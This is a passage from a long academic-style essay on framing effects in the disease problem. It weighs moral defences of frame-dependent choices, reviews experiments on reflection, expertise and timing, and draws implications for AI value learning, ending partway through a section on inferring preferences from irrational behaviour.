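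Horowitz offered a different explanation, which Dreisbach sets out. The phrase "fail to save" makes readers more likely to treat the single person as already dead, so that the death changes nothing, while "kill" makes them more likely to treat the person as alive, so that the death is a loss. Since losses weigh more than gains of the same size, the gap between killing and sparing someone feels larger than the gap between letting someone die and saving them. Horowitz used the disease problem as evidence that wording can shift the reference point in this way even when lives are at stake. She concluded that Quinn was wrong to think these were moral judgments.

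This could explain why killing seems worse than letting die, but it doesn't explain why driving over the trapped person seems forbidden. If the starting point is that the five are dead and the one is alive, the formula in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 article gives saving the five a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1, and killing the one a value of −2.25. The total is positive, so driving on ranks higher. On Dreisbach's reconstruction, Horowitz's own reference point gives the same ranking, which is the opposite of Quinn's judgment. A loss weight above 4.1 would reverse the ranking, but a ban on killing that depended on the loss weight would still disappear once there were enough people to save.

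### Kamm's reply

Kamm (1998) examined the psychologists' claims in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, published in the next issue of the same journal. In *Intricate ethics*, Kamm (2007) acknowledges that Kahneman's work could be used to reduce the moral distinction between harming and not aiding to a suspect distinction between losses and gains. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018) divides Kamm's reply into the claim that these two distinctions are different and the claim that a careful person's judgments about doing and allowing do not depend on framing.

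The case for the first claim is strong. Losses and gains describe the outcome for people, while doing and allowing describe how an agent's behaviour is connected to that outcome. Kamm points out that the disease kills people in both versions of the disease problem, so the decision-maker allows every death. The wording changes only whether the 400 deaths look like losses the programme fails to prevent or benefits it fails to provide. Because the problem contains no example of doing harm, the reversal can't show that doing and allowing are nothing more than losses and gains.

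Kamm also questions whether losses and gains explain people's moral reactions in psychologists' cases. In one, a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a blizzard, and people call this unfair. In another, a shop gets its shovels more cheaply but doesn't pass on the saving, and people accept this. Kahneman attributes the difference to customers feeling entitled to the usual price, so that a rise is a loss and the missing discount is only a forgone gain. Kamm replies that without the blizzard, the price rise no longer seems clearly unfair, even though the customer loses just as much. She thinks it matters whether the shop is profiting or protecting itself from a loss, which is a fact about the shop and not about the customer's reference point.

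Her second claim is less secure. Kamm counts an action as doing harm when it intrudes on another person's body or possessions, and neither programme does that. Colombo objects that this assumes a definition in advance, when philosophers are supposed to build the definition from people's judgments about cases. If those judgments vary with the wording, choosing a definition under which one of them is correct does not make them more reliable.

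Colombo is right that people's sense of who causes a death might depend on the wording, but this helps Horowitz less than it seems. People can disagree about whether a distant animal is a dog or a wolf, and a better description can change their minds, but the difference between dogs and wolves is still real. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) raises a related objection, that Horowitz overlooks how people reflect on their first moral reactions before relying on them.

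### When the programme itself seems to kill

Colombo explains the reversal by the distinction between doing and allowing. In the gain frame, the sure programme seems to do good for 200 people while allowing 400 deaths as a side effect. Allowing deaths is less objectionable than causing them, so people choose the certain good. In the loss frame, the same programme seems to kill 400 people, so they choose the chance of killing nobody. Colombo presents this as a psychological hypothesis and says it fits the original results as well as prospect theory does.

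The original results are consistent with both a moral aversion to causing deaths and prospect theory. Prospect theory also covers choices about money, where people show a similar pattern even though nobody dies. Colombo thinks moral choices need a separate explanation. That is possible, but it would mean that what looks like one habit has two causes.

Her hypothesis does not make the usual answers correct, either. If Kamm is right that the disease causes all the deaths, then people who think the sure programme kills people have misunderstood the situation and are applying a respectable moral principle to a case it doesn't fit. Their answers would be justified only if the text gave them good reason to think that the programme kills.

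The philosophers Sandra Dreisbach and Daniel Guevara argued in 2017 that it does. Chappell (2017), in *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects*, summarises their defence, which has roughly these premises:

1. The problem does not say how the programmes work or how the deaths come about.
2. "If the programme is adopted, 400 people will die" suggests that the programme causes the deaths, so the reader is choosing between certain harm and a gamble on harm.
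3. "If the programme is adopted, 200 people will be saved" suggests a rescue, so the reader is choosing between a certain benefit and a gamble on a benefit.
4. A non-consequentialist may be especially reluctant to cause certain harm, and may also find it easier to justify a certain rescue than a gamble that will probably save nobody.
5. So choosing the gamble in the loss frame and the sure programme in the gain frame can express one coherent moral view.

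If the premises are true, the two groups of respondents were judging different situations, so description invariance does not apply. The problem is vague. Dreisbach notes in her earlier dissertation that programmes to "combat the disease" could involve a vaccine, a treatment, a quarantine or killing mosquitoes, and that these raise different moral questions.

Vagueness makes many stories possible, but the defence works only if people had a particular one in mind. Dreisbach's dissertation contains a different story from the one she later told with Guevara. In the dissertation, readers of the gain frame imagine a vaccine that protects people who are still healthy, while readers of the loss frame imagine a treatment for people who are already infected. The treatment does not kill anyone. Both stories fit the usual choices, so we cannot tell from the choices which one people had in mind, if any.

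### Dying of the disease

Chappell thinks a small change to the wording would defeat the defence. If the loss frame said that 400 people "will die of the disease", it would attribute the deaths to the disease rather than the programme, but Chappell expects that people would still prefer to gamble. If so, the effect cannot depend on thinking that the programme causes the deaths. The argument is good if this prediction is correct, but Chappell did not test it.

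A commenter on Chappell's post replied that the new wording doesn't fix the problem. People often take "if A is done, B will happen" to mean that A causes B, so they could read "if the programme is adopted, 400 people will die of the disease" as saying that the programme causes these deaths, for instance by exposing the 400 people to infection or drawing doctors away from their hospitals. The commenter added that the reader knows nothing about the programme except its effect on these 400 people.

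In response, Chappell proposed saying that "there will still be 400 people who die of the disease". The commenter agreed that this would probably work, since "still" implies that the deaths were coming anyway. But "still" also reminds readers that everybody was going to die without a programme, which is the reference point that prospect theory associates with the gain frame. Both theories could therefore explain the result if fewer people gambled after reading the new wording, and if just as many gambled, the result would count against both unless readers had ignored the word.

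A better experiment would vary the cause and the wording separately. Some people would read that 400 patients die because the medicine does not work for them, and others that the medicine's side effects kill 400 people. Each version would also have a form that gives the number of survivors instead. The defence predicts that people gamble mainly when the medicine kills, whether they read about deaths or survivors. Prospect theory predicts that the wording has a large effect even when everyone knows the cause.

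Neither Chappell nor the commenter cites such an experiment, but Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, reports relevant results from studies with 1,106 participants in total. Participants who had seen all four descriptions from the disease problem rated statements about each programme separately, including "This program will kill many people" and "This program will harm many people". Ratings of these two statements did not differ significantly between the programmes. In another study, participants who answered the standard version of the problem picked their reasons from a list. About 20–30% of those who chose each programme said that it seemed less harmful, with no significant differences between the programmes.

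If "400 will die" normally suggested that a programme was deadly, people should have been more likely to say that it kills. The evidence is limited because these participants, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's, saw all four descriptions together. This may have helped them notice that the descriptions came in equivalent pairs.

In DeKay's experiment with selective descriptions, most people gambled when the sure option was described as "400 not saved" and the gamble only by its good side, even though "400 not saved" does not suggest that the programme kills anyone. Complete descriptions also shrank the usual framing effect, although "400 die and 200 do not die" leaves open whether the programme causes the deaths. Only one of the four scenarios was about human lives, but these results suggest that emphasis on good or bad outcomes has more influence than beliefs about who causes them.

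Some people may still read the loss frame the way the defence requires. If only a minority do, the defence could excuse their answers without explaining the overall effect.

### Why causing fewer deaths does not favour the gamble

Suppose everyone who reads the loss frame believes the programmes kill people. An aversion to causing deaths still would not clearly favour the gamble. The sure programme kills 400 people, and the gamble has a 2/3 chance of killing 600, which is also 400 on average. If a death you cause is k times as bad as a death you allow, both options have an expected badness of 400k. The extra weight cancels out, just as the loss weight does in prospect theory.

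Non-consequentialists have no established rule that breaks the tie either. *Duty and Doubt*, an article by a self-described deontologist (a non-consequentialist who bases ethics on duties), notes that deontologists have not offered a systematic account of how to act when the facts are uncertain. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes one for people who regard some duties as absolute. They give each outcome a "duty value", rule out any action whose expected duty value is too low, and choose the remaining action with the best expected results. If duty value falls by the same amount with each person killed, the sure programme and the gamble have the same expected duty value, so the rule either forbids both or permits both. If it permits both, it still does not choose between them, because their expected results are also equal.

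The defence therefore needs the extra premise that certain harm is especially bad. One way to express this is to add a penalty, H, for killing anyone at all, which does not grow with the number of victims. The sure programme always incurs the penalty, but the gamble incurs it only two-thirds of the time. Measuring H in caused deaths, the badness of each option is

sure programme: 400 + H

gamble: 2/3 × (600 + H) = 400 + 2H/3.

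If having killed anyone is as bad as H further deaths, the gamble is better by the equivalent of H/3 deaths. For example, if H is 60, the gamble is better by the equivalent of 20 deaths.

This produces the usual choice, but a minister with that penalty would also prefer a 2/3 chance of killing as many as 630 people to killing 400 for certain. At 630, the gamble kills 420 people on average, 20 more than the certain option, in exchange for a one-third chance of killing nobody. Some people may think that chance is worth the additional expected deaths, but the people at risk would have reason to object. An aversion to killing that comes from concern for the victims should give weight to every victim, not mainly the first.

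Another approach is to treat certain killing as forbidden and risky killing as merely undesirable. This has some appeal, since almost everyone accepts the small risk to others that comes with driving. But the rule would also permit a programme with a two-thirds chance of killing 600 people while forbidding one that is certain to kill 400. The risk it permits is far greater than the risk of driving, so the rule needs some justification beyond the usual belief that killing is worse than letting die.

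The gain frame also needs an extra premise. If each person saved counts equally, both programmes save 200 people on average and neither is better. We could add a bonus, R, for rescuing anyone at all. The sure programme always gets this bonus and the gamble gets it one-third of the time, so the sure programme is better by 2R/3. But it is unclear why a non-consequentialist should accept such a bonus. According to *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. If they are right, the moral distinction supports at most half of the pattern.

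The bonus would also affect the loss frame. Even if the sure programme kills 400 people, it leaves 200 alive who would otherwise have died of the disease, so it earns R for certain. The gamble's advantage falls to H/3 − 2R/3, which is positive only if H is more than twice R. Weighting H that heavily is coherent, and someone who thinks avoiding harm is much more important than providing benefits might well do so. But this is far more specific than an aversion to causing deaths, and the original results don't show that the respondents held such values.

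### Fairness as another moral reason

Żuradzki adds a reason to prefer the gamble that does not depend on who causes the deaths. If chance decides who benefits, each of the 600 people has a one-third probability of surviving under either programme. But under the gamble they all live or all die, whereas the sure programme leaves 200 survivors and 400 dead. Someone who cares about equal outcomes could therefore prefer the gamble even though it saves no more people on average.

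Dreisbach's story about an infected population suggests something similar: people might consider the experimental treatment the only fair choice because it gives everyone a chance. Fairness would matter most if the sure programme's 200 survivors were known in advance, perhaps because they live near a hospital. The other 400 would then have no chance under the sure programme and a one-third chance under the gamble.

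Participants in one of Żuradzki's studies saw fairness as relevant. The 164 participants rated the gamble in the gain frame as the fairest of the four descriptions, by a significant margin. Żuradzki concludes that moral reasons can help explain and justify the usual choices even in simple cases like this one, to which Bermúdez does not apply his defence of framing.

Fairness is a good reason to take the gamble, but it can't explain the reversal by itself. The chances and final outcomes are identical in both frames, so the gamble is equally egalitarian and fairness favours it in both, yet most people reject it when they read about lives saved. The participants even rated the gamble as fairer when it was described in terms of lives saved than in terms of deaths (p = 0.007). Framing seems to affect their judgments of fairness too, but if fairness drove their choices, the gamble should be more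 popular when it is described in terms of lives saved.

Someone could combine the two reasons by saying that equality matters more when distributing harms than when distributing benefits. This would give fairness more weight in the loss frame, but only for readers who think the programmes cause harm, so the explanation would depend on the same doubtful claim about how people read "400 will die".

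### Turning a difference in wording into a difference in outcome

Each defence in this section works by describing two seemingly identical outcomes in more detail until they differ. For example, "400 people are dead" becomes "the programme killed 400 people" in one case and "the disease killed 400 people" in the other. Philosophers call this finer individuation of outcomes. Once the outcomes differ, choosing differently between them is no longer inconsistent.

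The philosopher John Broome discusses the strategy in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" are different outcomes, his preferences are not circular.

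If we can distinguish outcomes however we like, we can excuse any framing effect. For example, we could say that "400 dead, described as deaths" is a different outcome from "400 dead, described as people not saved". Description invariance would then be impossible to violate, so it would place no constraint on our choices. Broome limits this by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

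If non-consequentialists are right, who causes the deaths passes Broome's test, because it gives a person a reason to prefer one outcome. The word "die" alone does not pass, because it makes no difference to anyone in the epidemic. However, we have to take a moral position to settle the matter with this test. A consequentialist will say that who causes the deaths is no more relevant than the wording, and the test cannot show that this is wrong.

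The difference in wording must also reflect a real difference between the programmes. A reader's mistaken belief that a programme kills people can make the reader's choice understandable, but it does not change what the programme does. A health ministry should not reject a harmless medicine because someone misunderstood a sentence about it.

### What a learner should do if the defence succeeds

A value-learning system built on the defence should represent who or what causes the deaths as part of the outcome. It would then score a programme that fails to save 400 people separately from one that kills 400 people. Fitting the 1981 answers requires opposite scores in the two frames, but these would no longer conflict, because the gain-frame scores would apply to rescue programmes and the loss-frame scores to programmes that kill.

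The system should then base its recommendation on what will cause the deaths, whether the official talks about survivors or deaths. If the 400 people will die of the disease because the medicine does not reach them, the system should use the judgments about rescue and recommend the sure programme. If side effects will kill them, it should use the judgments about killing and recommend the gamble. If the cause is unclear, it should ask.

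The disease is usually understood to be the only cause of death in the disease problem. If the defence succeeds, the loss-frame answers show what people would want if the programmes were dangerous, and are not evidence about the problem as usually understood. The defence clears the respondents of inconsistency, but it does not support a system that changes its recommendation whenever the wording changes from "saved" to "die".

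Designers would have to represent what causes the deaths, not only whether people end up worse off. Statisticians have studied counterfactual losses, which evaluate a decision partly by what would have happened under a different one. A loss that compared each programme with doing nothing would miss the difference between killing and failing to save. All 600 people are expected to die without a programme, so even a programme that killed 400 of them would leave nobody worse off. *The Application Matters* (2026) argues more generally that counterfactual losses cannot capture the medical principle "first, do no harm", because the principle concerns the relationship between an individual doctor and patient.

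The existing judgments are not enough to train such a system. The original respondents may have imagined a programme that kills whenever they read about deaths, and a rescue whenever they read about lives saved. A reward model would therefore fit the data equally well whether it responded to the imagined cause or to the wording. Designers could separate the two by collecting judgments on descriptions that state the cause, with each cause described once in terms of deaths and once in terms of lives saved. If people's choices depended on the cause, the system could learn a moral distinction that applies under any wording. If choices still depended on the wording, an aversion to causing deaths would not explain that dependence.

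## Whether people stand by frame-dependent choices on reflection

Arguments about causation, fairness and conflicting values can show that someone might have had a good reason to change their answer when the wording changed, but not that the person had that reason or would accept it if offered it. A more direct approach is to show people both descriptions, give them the arguments on each side and ask whether they still accept what they chose. Under this reflective test, a choice is an error if the person would disown it after considering this information.

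The test suits value learning because it lets the people whose values the system is supposed to learn judge their own choices. Kahneman and Tversky came to favour a version of it after other researchers disputed whether "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are equivalent. Kahneman wrote in 2000 that the decision-maker should consider both problems and judge whether they differ enough to justify different choices.

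In a 1984 article, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people who see their own conflicting answers are "typically puzzled". According to the article, even after rereading the problems, these people still want to play safe when the text mentions lives saved and gamble when it mentions lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman later wrote in his Nobel Prize biography that people who show framing effects wish their minds could avoid them.

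McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky published no data to support this. They did not report how many people thought their answers were a mistake, or whether they had asked everyone. They also did not report how people resolved the conflict. These people could not keep both choices and be consistent, and they might have given up the wish for consistency.

### Asking people about their own reversals

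Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, tested this with 31 psychology students. They answered nine pairs of problems on a computer, with the two problems in a pair never shown consecutively. For the disease problem, they rated their preference from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 10 (definitely the gamble). The average was 4.4 when the text described lives saved and 6.4 when it described deaths, and 65% of the students treated the two versions differently. Frisch then showed them both versions and asked whether people should treat the two situations the same way or differently, and only 10% said differently.

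That is about three students, whereas about 20 had changed their answers, so at least 17 of those 20 rejected the difference. The students did not simply favor consistency in every case. In another pair of problems, about how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, most thought the answer should depend on whether they had already paid $300 to join a club. Under economic theory, money already spent should make no difference. Frisch calls a case like the disease problem a true framing effect, because people reject the difference in their own answers, and a case like the tennis problem a pseudo framing effect, because they defend it.

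This is the best evidence for Kahneman and Tversky's claim, but the sample was very small. People can also change their answer on a ten-point scale without reversing their choice, and a shift of a point or two is probably easier to disown than a switch from one programme to the other.

Frisch's 1993 experiments gave a more mixed result. McKenzie and colleagues report that among people whose answers to the disease problem changed with the wording, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same. The remaining 31% and 53% therefore did not regard their own inconsistency as an error.

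McKenzie and colleagues went further by giving people arguments. Their participants first read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. In the gain frame, 71% chose the sure programme, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about 20% of participants showed a framing effect in their own answers. The researchers then put the two versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked how reasonable it was to respond differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4, slightly on the reasonable side. People who had shown the effect gave an average of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1.

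Participants then read the argument for consistency that only outcomes and probabilities matter. They also read the value-conflict argument against consistency, that different descriptions can bring out different reasonable goals. The ratings barely changed, whether or not people had shown a framing effect.

This contradicts Kahneman's prediction that people who show the effect wish they could avoid it, but it does not establish that they would keep their choices. Participants rated how reasonable it is to respond differently, and someone can think that is reasonable and still want to change their own answer. An average near zero could also result from strong opposing views that cancel out.

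The experiment has other limits. Everyone read both arguments, so each might have persuaded some people and the effects might have cancelled out. The results cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly difficult comprehension question about the arguments. Excluding the rest makes sense, because the experiment can't really test how people reflect on arguments they haven't understood, but we don't know what those people would think if they did understand. The study was also still in preparation when McKenzie and colleagues described it in 2025.

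A related experiment makes it less likely that the arguments cancelled each other out. Participants read about a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Some read an argument for ignoring the wording, some read an argument for paying attention to it, some read both, and some read neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments made no significant difference. However, patients can learn something from a doctor's choice of words, which may not be true of people reading the disease problem.

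In another experiment, people rated how lean some ground beef was after reading that it was "85% lean" and again after reading that it was "15% fat", and could then change their ratings. At first, 45% gave different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, 15% of all participants revised their ratings, mostly to make them match, so at least two-thirds of those who had given different ratings kept them. Only 2% made changes after reading arguments for and against consistency.

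In both the beef and the disease experiments, people who had shown a framing effect were more likely to defend it. They may have answered differently because they already thought the wording mattered, or they may have defended the difference afterward because they did not want to call themselves unreasonable. Since everyone made their choices before giving an opinion about consistency, these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

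### Revising choices to fit a rule

People seem much more willing to correct themselves in an experiment about money. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, in three stages.

First, the participants saw six standard rules for choosing between lotteries and decided, for each one, whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. One rule, called transitivity, says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. About 85% accepted each standard rule. Only about 10% accepted the reversed version of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the same situation, so the participants were not just agreeing to anything that looked like a rule.

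Next, they made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers picked questions that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Finally, whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the rule and the choices together. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule but kept their choices in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

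The 47% is a share of conflicts, not of people, and one person could have from none to 22 conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the conflicts in that 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, but they warn against concluding that every broken rule is a mistake. The 37% resemble Kahneman and Tversky's story of people who wanted to keep both their choices and the principle those choices violated.

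These results don't directly contradict those of McKenzie and colleagues, because the experiments differ in several ways.

| | McKenzie and colleagues, disease problem | Nielsen and Rehbeck |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Hypothetical lives | Real money |
| Principle | Description invariance | Six rules about lotteries, none of them about wording |
| When people judged the principle | After choosing, with both versions in view | Before choosing, without knowing which lotteries it would apply to |
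| What they read afterwards | An argument for the principle and one against it | An explanation of how their choices broke the rule |
| What they then did | Rated how reasonable it is to respond differently | Changed their choices, dropped the rule, did both or did neither |

The order of the stages probably matters a great deal. Someone who has already accepted a rule may feel pressure to follow it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not give people an argument for breaking it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes asking people to endorse a rule first as one of two main approaches. In the other, researchers confront people with their inconsistent choices without first asking them to endorse an abstract rule. Both approaches involve some teaching, and what researchers teach could affect what people reject.

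The difference between lives and money probably isn't the whole explanation. In 1974 the psychologist Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against independence, the rule that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same way with a third. Independence is also one of the six rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested, but McKenzie and colleagues say that Slovic and Tversky's arguments had little effect on people's views either.

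In the lottery experiment, the rule closest to description invariance says that a person who chooses one lottery over another should make the same choice whenever that pair comes up, and 85% of participants accepted it. But someone can accept this rule without agreeing that a question about survivors and a question about deaths are identical. The experiment therefore shows that many people will correct choices that break their own principles, but it doesn't show that description invariance is one of those principles.

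### Expertise, delay and time pressure

If framing effects came from careless reading or poor reasoning, careful experts should show smaller ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read a version of the disease problem with 800 people at risk and a similar problem about a nuclear accident with 600 at risk. One problem described lives saved and the other described deaths, in random order.

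The researchers measured the framing effect using only the first problem each person saw. Among philosophers, 79% gambled when the text described deaths and 32% when it described people being saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other participants. Reading about deaths multiplied the odds of gambling by 7.9 for philosophers and 6.4 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects, had expertise on them or already had a stable opinion about them were no less affected by the framing than other philosophers.

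The researchers also asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before they could answer. These participants took a median of 77 seconds over the first problem, compared with 45 seconds for the others, but the framing effect was no smaller among them.

This is strong evidence that general reasoning skill and a little extra thought do not remove the effect. It is weaker evidence about the reflective test, because nobody saw the same problem in both wordings or had to say whether they stood by their answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also acknowledge that such a strong effect among experts could mean the experts were responding to something relevant.

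Studies that limit thinking time have produced conflicting results. In *Moderators of framing effects in variations of the Asian Disease problem*, Diederich, Wyszynski and Ritov (2018) had students make hundreds of quick choices about diseases, with the options shown as pie charts. Their analysis covers 43 students and 16,432 choices. With three seconds to decide, students gambled 46.3% of the time in the gain frame and 56.2% in the loss frame, a gap of about 10 points. With one second, they gambled 37.3% and 63.7% of the time, a gap of about 26 points.

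The larger effect under the one-second limit looks like an impulse that fades as people think, but tiredness or habit could also have contributed, because every student completed the three-second choices first in each session. Under the one-second limit, students took only about half a second on average to respond, which is hardly enough time to consider what happens to the people in the problem.

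Longer time limits have had the opposite effect. Diederich and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects, and a 2007 experiment in which the effect was smaller when people had 35 seconds than when they had 95. They suggest that one second allows only an intuitive reaction, while a minute or more gives people time to infer things the text does not say. If they are right, a few more seconds might help someone understand a chart, but more time with a single description could strengthen its influence.

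Their experiment is also relevant to the idea that people gamble to avoid causing deaths. The leukaemia and AIDS versions said that the treatments had fatal side effects, while the version about an unusual infection did not. In the loss frame, students gambled slightly less often for leukaemia (58.8%) than for the infection (63.1%). An aversion to causing deaths should have made them gamble more often for leukaemia. However, they read each scenario only once, before a long series of rapid choices.

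### Other attempts to reduce the effect

Researchers have tried several other ways of debiasing people who make choices like these, with mixed results:

- **Complete descriptions.** As DeKay found, describing both sides of each option shrinks the effect but does not remove it.
- **Answering both versions.** The effect is often smaller when the same person answers both. It was 16 points in the disease experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, compared with about 30 in large surveys where each person saw one version. Researchers commonly think this is because people notice the similarity.
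- **Group discussion.** In a 1986 experiment, people answered several problems alone, including a variation of the disease problem, and then reconsidered them in groups with the same wording. Groups showed a smaller effect, though they were also seeing the problems for a second time.
- **Professional experience.** Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts showed the effect more often than college students did.
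- **Personal relevance.** Diederich and colleagues cite a study of medical treatment decisions in which patients showed a smaller effect than students.
- **Feedback.** Diederich and colleagues told students the outcome after every choice, and a large framing effect remained. But this told them only whether a gamble had paid off, not whether they were being consistent.

The more successful methods give people information about the other side of the problem or make them look at the problem again. This fits the view that a single wording directs attention to some facts and away from others. But a smaller gap between frames does not show that people's choices have improved, since they could become more consistent by settling on either programme.

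### Whether people give the same answer twice

Some people change their answers even when the wording stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, number of child dependents and time on the waiting list. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session.

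When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when the comparison was difficult, with several features favouring each patient. People who took longer to answer were also somewhat less consistent, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

This is a useful baseline for studies in which each person answers both versions of the disease problem. About 20% of participants in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues switched in line with the wording, but some of them might also have switched if they had read the same version twice. Asking those people whether they endorse responding to the frame would misdescribe what they did. But random switching can't explain the whole result, because it wouldn't consistently make the sure programme more popular in the gain frame.

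The kidney study does not isolate the effect of time. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions on the screen each time, so that people would not remember earlier comparisons. Some people might therefore have changed their answers because the layout changed.

Other changes seem more systematic. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time. They might have grown tired and started ignoring relevant facts, or worked out what they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from clearer priorities but not those that come from fatigue, and that we can't tell from choices alone which has occurred.

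The instability also made people's choices harder to predict. For one common type of preference model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among the least stable people than among the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse with time after training. People's judgments about their own framing effects might be equally unstable, but none of the framing experiments above asked people again days later.

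### Which choice people would give up

The reflective test assumes that reflection improves people's judgments. Slovic and Tversky made a similar suggestion in 1974, that people should accept a rational principle more readily as they understand it better. McKenzie and colleagues object that researchers who presumably understand these principles very well still disagree about them. They also warn that an argument's effect may depend on its wording.

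The principles people use when they reflect can depend on which examples they have just seen. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Some had first read about pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people, and others about dropping him through a trapdoor. In both cases the man's death is a means of saving the five, so the doctrine treats them alike. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the pushing case, compared with 50% after the trapdoor case.

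Philosophers did not show a significant difference on that question, but they did on a principle about harming people face to face. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, philosophers' support for double effect was 62% with one order of cases and 46% with another. The later study did not replicate this effect, so the order of examples does not always affect people's reflection. But a designer can't assume that people have fixed principles before they are tested.

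Order also affects which choice people keep. In the disease and nuclear problems, participants' second answers moved towards the answer typical of the frame they saw first. People who first read about lives saved were more likely to play safe when they later read about deaths, and people who first read about deaths were more likely to gamble when they later read about lives saved. Both groups became more consistent, but in opposite directions. A learning system that treated this consistency as proof of a considered view would still be learning from the wording of the first question.

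Frisch noted in 1989 that a person's agreement that the two versions deserve the same answer does not show which answer they truly prefer. Her participants said whether the versions should be treated alike, but not which programme they would then choose.

Even when people have clearly made a mistake, reflection may not settle how to correct it. The most convincing case for the reflective test is Tversky and Kahneman's bets about money, where everyone who saw the bets already added up rejected the worse combination. But people could avoid that combination either by gambling on the gain or by accepting the sure loss, and rejecting it did not commit them to a particular one of these changes.

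The test may also be too lenient when other people bear the consequences. A health minister might stand by a habit of choosing the safe option when staff describe outcomes as lives saved and the gamble when they describe them as deaths. As the example of two outbreaks showed, that habit can save ten fewer people at the same odds, so the minister's sincere approval would not make it a good policy for the people at risk.

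A better test would show people both descriptions, in random order, and then ask for one final choice between the programmes. If the sure programme were equally popular whichever description came first, that would be good evidence that people hold a view that does not depend on the frame. If its popularity changed with the order, people would still lack such a view even after comparing the descriptions directly. None of the experiments above reports this result for the disease problem.

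## Why choices alone cannot show what is bias and what is preference

The reflective experiments asked people what they thought of their own choices. A value-learning system often has only the choices, though it may have millions of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no number of choices, under any number of different wordings, is enough to determine whether the wording misleads people or whether they care about it. The system also needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and it can't get these from watching what people do.

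### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a decision-maker into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner turns those wants into action, and includes the person's reasoning, biases and misunderstandings. Together, the two produce the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation.

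An observer has to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world works. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. For example, someone who always saves as many lives as possible could, as far as their behaviour shows, want everyone to die but have a planner that ignores that preference.

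Researchers already knew that different reward functions can lead to the same choices. For example, doubling every reward leaves a person's choices unchanged, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of the options stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. If the person may be irrational, more environments do not necessarily help, because the person can make different mistakes in each one.

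A system that cannot tell which reward function is correct could perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the system does, its regret under at least one possible reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

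Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this works for rewards and planners. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour anyway.
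- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Each observed action earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

If a pair fits the person's behaviour, running its planner on its reward function reproduces that behaviour. A few more lines of code turn this program into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

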